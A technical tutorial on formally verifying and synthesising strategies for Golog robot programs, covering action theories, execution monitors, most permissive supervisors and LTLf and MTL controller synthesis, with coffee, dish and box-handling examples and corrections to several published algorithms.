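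The returned condition shows the user which fact to look up. If the robot always starts with empty hands, the user can add ¬HoldingCoffee to the axioms, and the answer becomes a definite no. Adding a fact merely because it makes the proof succeed would be a mistake. If nobody can guarantee the fact in advance, the user can check the condition on the real robot before each run. Until then, a requirement that the axioms leave undetermined counts as unproved, because at least one initial state they permit violates it.

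**The run does not finish.** The user first has to find out where the verifier is stuck. If it is still building the graph, shorter lists of objects will help. If it is waiting for the prover, it may help to switch provers, simplify the conditions, or rewrite the theory with two variables so that a decision procedure applies. If the labels keep changing, the theory probably needs one of the restrictions that guarantee convergence. The completed rounds may already contain a violation, but finding none is not evidence that the program is correct. A proof for a queue of three also does not cover a queue of five. Extending it takes a separate argument, such as the earlier count of how many actions can come before Sue's turn.

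### What a positive result covers

A proof is about the program and the action theory. It applies to the real robot only as far as the theory correctly describes the robot and its surroundings, which the verifier cannot check.

Claßen's dish theory leaves out preconditions and the robot's location, so its axioms allow the robot to load a dish in room 1 while standing in the kitchen. This is harmless as long as the robot arrives, because the program sends it to the right room first. If a closed door stops it halfway, the theory cannot express what went wrong. The theory's only exogenous action is the appearance of a dirty dish, so it doesn't cover a person who carries a dish between rooms or takes one off the robot.

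A single missing exogenous action can reverse a result. Suppose that the coffee robot may drop its cup:

```
drop    possible if HoldingCoffee;  makes HoldingCoffee false
```

If this happens just after pickupCoffee, the next instruction is bringCoffee(sue), which is impossible without coffee. The robot gets stuck and never selects the next request, which is Joe's. The service property held before but is now false, although the program has not changed.

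One problem Hofmann describes in *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* is that a robot can drop objects. Golog programs usually treat grasping an object as one action that always works if its precondition holds. On a real robot, a separate software layer carries out the action and reports only success or failure to the program. That layer can correct a slightly wrong estimate of where a cup stands, but it can't recover a cup from the floor if the arm doesn't reach that far, so the program has to include a dropped cup as a possible outcome.

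Other problems come from the order and timing of actions. Hofmann's examples involve two robots, Caesar and a logistics robot that carries workpieces between machines:

- The logistics robot needs its camera to locate a workpiece, and the camera takes several seconds to start. But the camera can also interfere with a machine's light barrier, so the robot should switch it off when it doesn't need it.
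- Caesar has to calibrate its arm before using it, and the arm swings around while it calibrates. The robot must therefore do this before it drives up to a table.
- In one model of a gripper, the gripper loses precision with use and needs recalibration after two operations. Recalibrating while it holds an object would drop the object.

The lower layer cannot solve these problems alone because it has no information about the program's next actions. If it receives the grasp command only when the grasp is due, it is too late to start the camera or to calibrate the arm in open space. Hofmann concludes that no formal guarantee about these problems is possible while the details remain hidden in the lower layer.

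The remedy is to include these details in the model the verifier checks. Hofmann models each component as a small automaton with clocks. The camera, for example, can be off, starting or on, and starting takes four to six seconds. Rules connect the components to the program, such as "the camera is off while the robot drives". Proofs about the combined system then cover the components too, but they still rely on the automata being accurate, so they don't apply if the camera takes eight seconds to start.

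### Watching the program while it runs

No model contains everything, so a robot also needs a way to notice when reality departs from it. De Giacomo, Reiter and Soutchanski, in *Execution Monitoring of High-Level Robot Programs*, add a monitor to a Golog interpreter. After each action or test, the monitor does the following:

1. It observes whether anything has happened that the robot did not do.
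2. If so, it checks whether the rest of the program can still finish from the new situation. If it can, the robot carries on.
3. Otherwise, the monitor looks for the shortest sequence of actions after which the rest of the program can finish, and puts this sequence in front of it.

The programmer appends the goal to the program as a final test, so the program can finish only if it has reached the goal. In the demonstration, a robot stacks lettered blocks to spell "rome" while another agent interferes. The agent first covers several blocks, but enough remain free that the monitor does nothing. When the agent then covers the last free "o", the monitor inserts one action, which moves the block on top of an "o" to the table, and the robot resumes. A later disturbance buries the "o" the robot needs under three blocks, and the monitor inserts three such actions. The original program contains no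 instructions for handling these disturbances.

As defined, the monitor does not work for endless programs. It decides whether an event matters by checking whether the program can still finish, which an endless program never can. Every request for coffee would therefore look like a failure that no sequence of actions could repair. De Giacomo and colleagues leave non-terminating programs to future work. One workaround is to monitor each round separately. If the coffee robot drops Sue's cup, the rest of the round is bringCoffee(sue), and the shortest repair is pickupCoffee.

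A monitor also changes what has to be verified, because a proof about the original program does not cover the actions that the monitor inserts. The repair only has to make the goal reachable, so it may break a safety requirement, for instance by moving a block that the robot must not touch. De Giacomo and colleagues formulate correctness conditions for the monitored system, for example that the monitor always finds a new program and that every way of finishing this program satisfies the goal. These conditions concern only final situations, so a safety requirement would need a temporal formula about the program and the monitor together.

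The monitor also depends on every outside event being observed. De Giacomo and colleagues admit that this is unrealistic, since a robot may notice that a sandwich is gone without having seen a dog eat it. They suggest that the robot compare the facts it senses with those it expects and invent an action to explain each difference. This works only for facts the robot can sense.

Monitoring has also been used outside laboratory block worlds. Linköping University's *The Execution Monitoring Project* integrated a monitor based on temporal logic into an unmanned helicopter to deal with mechanical faults, wrong assumptions and interference by others. Such a monitor can detect a violation of a safety property as soon as it happens, if the sensors register it. It can never detect a violation of a liveness property, such as the requirement that the robot eventually serve Sue, because the robot might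 still serve her later. The programmer has to give this requirement a deadline to make it checkable during a run.

### Agents driven by language models

All these proofs use the fact that the program's text and the axioms determine which actions can come next. In *No future for LLM-based agents without Formal Dialogue Verification*, Nieves, Brännström and Guerrero (2026) argue that agents based on large language models, by contrast, are erratic and offer no guarantee of behaving as expected. They propose verifying the agents' dialogues with formal methods, which could establish basic properties of the agents' behaviour.

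A programmer can already verify a Golog program that uses a language model for part of its work by treating the model's outputs as exogenous actions. Suppose a model takes in what people in the office say and turns it into requests for coffee. The proof of the service property covers every sequence of requests that the queue accepts, so it holds whatever the model outputs, as long as the model can only send requests. But the proof doesn't show that the requests match what people said. If Joe asks for coffee and the model sends requestCoffee(sue), the robot will serve Sue and still satisfy the property.

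## Changing the program when the property fails

In a run that violates a requirement, the robot chooses some of the steps and its environment chooses the others. The dish robot can leave room r1 dirty forever because its program lets it pick r2 in every round. The programmer can remove this choice by making the robot visit the rooms in a fixed order. The robot then returns to r1 as long as every round ends.

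A spilled cup of coffee is different, because the programmer cannot delete the bump that caused it. The robot may still be able to act so that a bump does no harm. Verification checks whether all runs of the program satisfy the property, while synthesis is the search for a strategy, a way of making the robot's choices that leaves only runs that satisfy it.

### A game with six positions

Suppose the coffee robot has filled a cup and may put a lid on it before setting off. On the way, the environment decides whether somebody bumps into the robot:

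```
A   full cup, no lid      robot:         putLid → B    carry → C
B   full cup, lid on      robot:         carry → D
C   on the way, no lid    environment:   calm → E      bump → F
D   on the way, lid on    environment:   calm → E      bump → E
E   coffee delivered
F   coffee spilled
```

The property "the robot eventually delivers the coffee" fails from A because of the run carry, bump. To find out whether the robot can force a delivery, we work backwards from E. A position where the robot moves is winning if at least one move leads to a winning position, and a position where the environment moves is winning only if every move does. The first round adds D, the second B and the third A. C is never added, because a bump leads to F. The robot can therefore force a delivery by putting the lid on first.

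| Start | Do all runs deliver? | Does some run deliver? | Can the robot force it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | yes | yes |
| B | yes | yes | yes |
| C | no | yes | no |

In the notation for fixpoints, the winning positions are

```
μZ. Delivered  ∨  (robot's turn ∧ ⟨−⟩Z)  ∨  (environment's turn ∧ ⟨−⟩⊤ ∧ [−]Z)
```

### Games described by programs

De Giacomo, Lespérance and Pearce (2010), in *Situation Calculus-based Programs for Representing and Reasoning about Game Structures*, carry out this computation on programs. They express properties in a language based on alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), whose operators express what a group of agents can achieve whatever the others do. In their programming language, GameGolog, every open choice is assigned to an agent. For example, [robot δ1 | δ2] means that the robot chooses between δ1 and δ2, and the decision appears in the situation as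 a separate action.

Each node of the characteristic graph then belongs to either the robot or the environment. At the robot's nodes, the pre-image is the same as in ordinary verification. At the environment's nodes, some edge must be possible and every possible edge must lead into the current labels. The computation may run forever, but it always stops if no fluent has arguments. If the initial state is completely known, the labels also give the robot a strategy, which is to choose in each step an action that leads to a label from an earlier round.

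In one example from De Giacomo and colleagues, a child asks for candy or sleeps until the mother accepts a request. If she may reject every request, the child cannot force her to accept. They then change her program so that she always accepts a request that follows a rejection, and they state that the child can now succeed. But in the printed program the environment also decides who acts next, so it can let the child ask forever without the mother answering. The result holds if the environment's program has priority, as in the earlier model they adapt, because the mother then has to answer each request before the child acts again.

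In another version, the mother follows the new rule only if she is not insensitive, and the axioms do not determine whether she is. With the same correction, the child can succeed if and only if ¬Insensitive holds at the start.

### Removing as few runs as possible

A strategy may discard many harmless runs. De Giacomo, Lespérance and Muise (2012), in *On Supervising Agents in Situation-Determined ConGolog*, instead look for a supervisor that leaves the agent as much freedom as possible. The supervisor can block some actions but not others. For instance, a babysitter can keep a child indoors but cannot keep the child clean in a wet garden. If the child must not get muddy, the babysitter has to forbid going outside, even though that is harmless in itself.

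They prove that a most permissive supervisor always exists and is unique. If two sets of runs both meet the specification without requiring that an uncontrollable action be blocked, their union does too, so there is a largest such set. This set may be empty, in which case the supervisor has to forbid everything.

In the main example, an agent picks an object, uses it any number of times and then discards it. If the object breaks during use, the agent has to repair it. The specification allows each object to break only once. If the supervisor cannot prevent breakage, the agent must discard an object right after repairing it, because further use might break it again.

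The largest set may be infinite, and no program may describe it. The researchers therefore also give a rule for supervising the agent step by step. Before each controllable action, the rule checks every sequence of uncontrollable actions that could come directly after it, and blocks the action if one of them violates the specification. According to their theorem, this allows exactly the complete runs of the most permissive supervisor. A small program shows that the rule checks too little:

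```
ramp  |  ( lift ; ( up | ( down ; stairs ; ( arrive | spill ) ) ) )
```

The robot must never spill, and the supervisor cannot control up, down or spill. After lift, up and down are both harmless, so the rule allows the robot to take the lift. If the lift goes down, the rule blocks the stairs, which strands the robot in the basement. The most permissive supervisor allows only the ramp. A correct rule would also have to check that the robot can still finish under supervision wherever the uncontrollable actions take it.

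The theory considers only runs that end in a final configuration. An endless program has no such runs, so its most permissive supervisor allows nothing. De Giacomo and colleagues suggest treating every configuration as final, which works for safety properties, but then a robot also complies if the supervisor blocks it immediately. For finite domains, they expect that existing methods for finite-state systems can compute the supervisor in advance. *Hierarchical Agent Supervision* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2018) simplifies the task by first finding a supervisor for an abstract model and then refining its actions one at a time. The abstract model must correctly represent which detailed actions the supervisor can control.

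### Synthesis with a guaranteed answer

*LTLf Synthesis on First-Order Agent Programs in Nondeterministic Environments*, by Hofmann and Claßen, gives a method that always stops, even if the initial state is not fully known. It needs the same three restrictions as verification: conditions in C2, an acyclic action theory and a program with only ground actions.

Hofmann and Claßen divide the actions between the agent and the environment. An uncertain outcome becomes an optional environment action after the agent's own action:

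```
take(b1) ; ( drop(b1) | nil )
```

The agent and the environment need not take turns, so the environment may act several times in a row. In each configuration, a policy selects a set of allowed next actions. The set must include every environment action possible there, and it may be empty only if the program may stop. The environment then picks one action from the set. If the program may stop and the policy has selected no agent action, the run may also end there. The policy is correct if every run that ends in this way satisfies the requirement.

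The requirement is a formula of LTLf, the version of LTL for finite runs. To check it, Hofmann and Claßen extend the finite system built from types and net effects, so that each state also records the part of the formula that the run still has to satisfy. They compute this part with equivalences such as

```
F φ   ≡   φ  ∨  X F φ
```

If φ holds now, Fφ is satisfied. Otherwise, Fφ must hold in the next state. There may be several ways to satisfy a formula, so each state stores a set of alternatives.

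A state is final if the program may stop there, and accepting if the run so far satisfies the formula. If every reachable final state is accepting, the original program is already correct. Otherwise the search for a strategy begins:

1. Choose a set H of states that are both final and accepting. In these states the robot may rest.
2. Work backwards from H, as in the game with the lid, to find the states from which the robot can force a return to H.
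3. Check that these include the initial states, and that the robot can also return to H after any environment action that interrupts its rest.
4. If the check fails, try another set H.

With n candidate states there are 2ⁿ sets, but trying them all is unnecessary because the union of two sets that work also works. The search could start with all candidates and delete those that fail.

The printed algorithm also needs a correction. Suppose there is a dirty dish, a person may take it away, and the robot's only action leaves it where it is. The program may stop at any time, and the requirement is that nothing is dirty at the end. The only environment action leads to a good state, so the algorithm counts the current state as winning and returns a strategy of waiting for the person. But the run may end in the current state, with the dish still dirty. In a state that is final but not accepting,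 the algorithm should therefore also require an agent action that leads to a winning state.

### Dishes and boxes

Hofmann and Claßen tested their method on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. The strategies for the dish robot keep most of the system's states, for example 413 of 483 with three rooms and one dish. Adding a dish increases the running time (see the previous section) more than adding a room does, because the program picks dishes inside its inner loops.

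In the second domain, a robot moves boxes between two shelves. A box may contain any number of objects, and the axioms don't specify which are fragile. The environment may make the robot drop a box, which breaks all fragile objects in it unless the robot has added bubble wrap. The requirement is that at some point everything in box b1 is unbroken and on the second shelf.

| Boxes | States | States in the strategy | Time |
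|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 162 | 46 | 11.8 seconds |
| 2 | 7,584 | 2,038 | 3 hours 42 minutes |
| 3 | | | over 4 hours |

The steep increase has two causes. Moving or dropping a box affects objects that the action doesn't name, so regression produces formulas with more quantifiers. The system also considers every order in which the robot could handle the boxes, although the order makes no difference.

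The robot cannot always follow such a strategy, because a policy may by definition depend on facts about the world that the robot does not know. For example, a policy may skip the bubble wrap in worlds where the box contains nothing fragile, even though the robot cannot look inside. A uniform strategy exists in this case, since adding wrap every time is always safe. No uniform strategy exists when the robot has to deliver to Sue without knowing which side of the corridor her office is on. De Giacomo and colleagues had already pointed out this difficulty for games with an incompletely known initial state.

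### What finite runs mean for an endless program

On a finite run, "eventually always" and "always eventually" both mean that the condition holds at the end. The dish robot's requirement, FG ¬∃x∃y. DirtyDish(x, y), therefore means only that no dish is dirty in any room when the run stops. The loop must also be able to stop. Hofmann and Claßen use δ*, which may end after any round. The infinite loop from the coffee example has no final configuration, so no policy exists for it.

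They assume that the environment eventually stops acting. Their formal definition, however, covers endless runs too, and requires the policy to come to rest again and again on each of them. If a policy meets this definition, some results carry over to endless runs:

| Requirement | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|
| Gφ | yes, because φ has held throughout at every rest |
| every request leads to a selection | yes, because by each rest the robot has selected all earlier requests |
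| GFφ | yes, because φ holds at every rest |
| FGφ | no, because φ may fail between rests |

The definition can also be too strict. For example, a coffee robot may be allowed to stop after any round, while the environment sends a new request during every delivery. Somebody is then waiting at the end of every round, so the robot can never stop with all requests served, and no policy meets the definition. Yet the robot serves everyone on every endless run. The dish domain avoids this problem because each dish can become dirty only once.

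For an endless program, the programmer can therefore use synthesis to find good choices for a limited number of requests, write these choices into the loop, and verify the result with a method for infinite runs.

### Deciding when to act

The camera and the calibration of the robot's arm involve another kind of choice, because the robot has to decide when to act as well as what to do. If the camera takes five seconds to start, a requirement in metric temporal logic (MTL) is

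```
G( Occ(cameraOn)  ⊃  G≤5 ¬Occ(grasp) )
```

The robot can switch the camera on as it sets off and, if the drive takes less than five seconds, wait on arrival for the remaining time. This works however long the drive takes.

Hofmann and Lakemeyer (2021) compute such controllers automatically in *Controller Synthesis for Golog Programs over Finite Domains with Metric Temporal Constraints*. They split each action into a start, which the robot controls, and an end, which the environment controls. They turn the program into an automaton, combine it with automata for the robot's components, and apply a known synthesis method for MTL. The controller only inserts actions for the components, so the program's own actions keep their effects. The method requires a finite domain, a completely known initial state and a program that terminates. The user must also fix the number of clocks and their precision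 in advance.

Hofmann and Schupp (2022), in *Controlling Golog Programs against MTL Constraints*, skip the translation and search the program's steps directly. They add clocks to the action theory so that action preconditions can include time limits. Their decidability result again requires a finite domain. They consider only finite runs because MTL is undecidable on infinite ones, so the result does not cover a non-terminating program as a whole.

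According to *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots*, synthesis for arbitrary Golog programs with time constraints does not scale well. Hofmann therefore adds a second method that, under simplifying assumptions, reduces the problem to finding a path through a timed automaton, which existing tools can do. This method scales better, but it starts from a fixed plan instead of a program with open choices.

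### Program, theory or requirement

If the violation depends on a choice by the robot, restricting that choice is usually the safest change. The restriction only removes runs, so every property that held on all runs still holds, as long as the robot doesn't get stuck as a result. Claims that some run exists need to be checked again, because that run may have been removed. For example, a coffee robot that may no longer wait loses its idle run.

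The programmer can write a simple rule, such as "always add bubble wrap before taking a box", instead of installing the computed strategy as it is. The rule adds one line to the program and is easier to review than a table with 2,038 states. The programmer can verify the program with this rule, and the robot can follow it without knowing what is in the box.

An impossible step in the violation again points to an error in the action theory. Such errors are more dangerous in synthesis, because a strategy may rely on them. De Giacomo and colleagues note that neither player can force a win from an empty board in their tic-tac-toe example. But in their printed successor state axiom, a cell stays blank after a player has marked it. Marks then never block anyone, so the first player can always complete a row in three moves.

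Assumptions about the environment need similar care. The earlier fairness formula for the coffee robot requires good service only on runs where the robot acts infinitely often. This is harmless when the program is fixed and the robot always continues. But if the formula is the goal for synthesis over endless runs, a strategy can satisfy it by having the robot stop acting, which makes the premise false, even though nobody gets coffee. An assumption should therefore restrict only the environment's behavior.

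The requirement may be too weak. In the dish domain, a dish no longer counts as dirty in a room once it is on the robot, so a winning strategy may end with the robot in the kitchen, still carrying the dishes. Adding ¬∃x. OnRobot(x) to the final condition rules this out.

If no strategy wins against every environment, the programmer can change the environment, for instance by limiting the queue, or accept a weaker guarantee. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) describes best-effort strategies for planning problems without first-order conditions. A strategy is best-effort if no other strategy succeeds against all the same environments and at least one more. For example, if the robot has no lid for its cup, carrying the coffee to Sue is still better than leaving it at the machine, because the coffee reaches her whenever nobody bumps into the robot.
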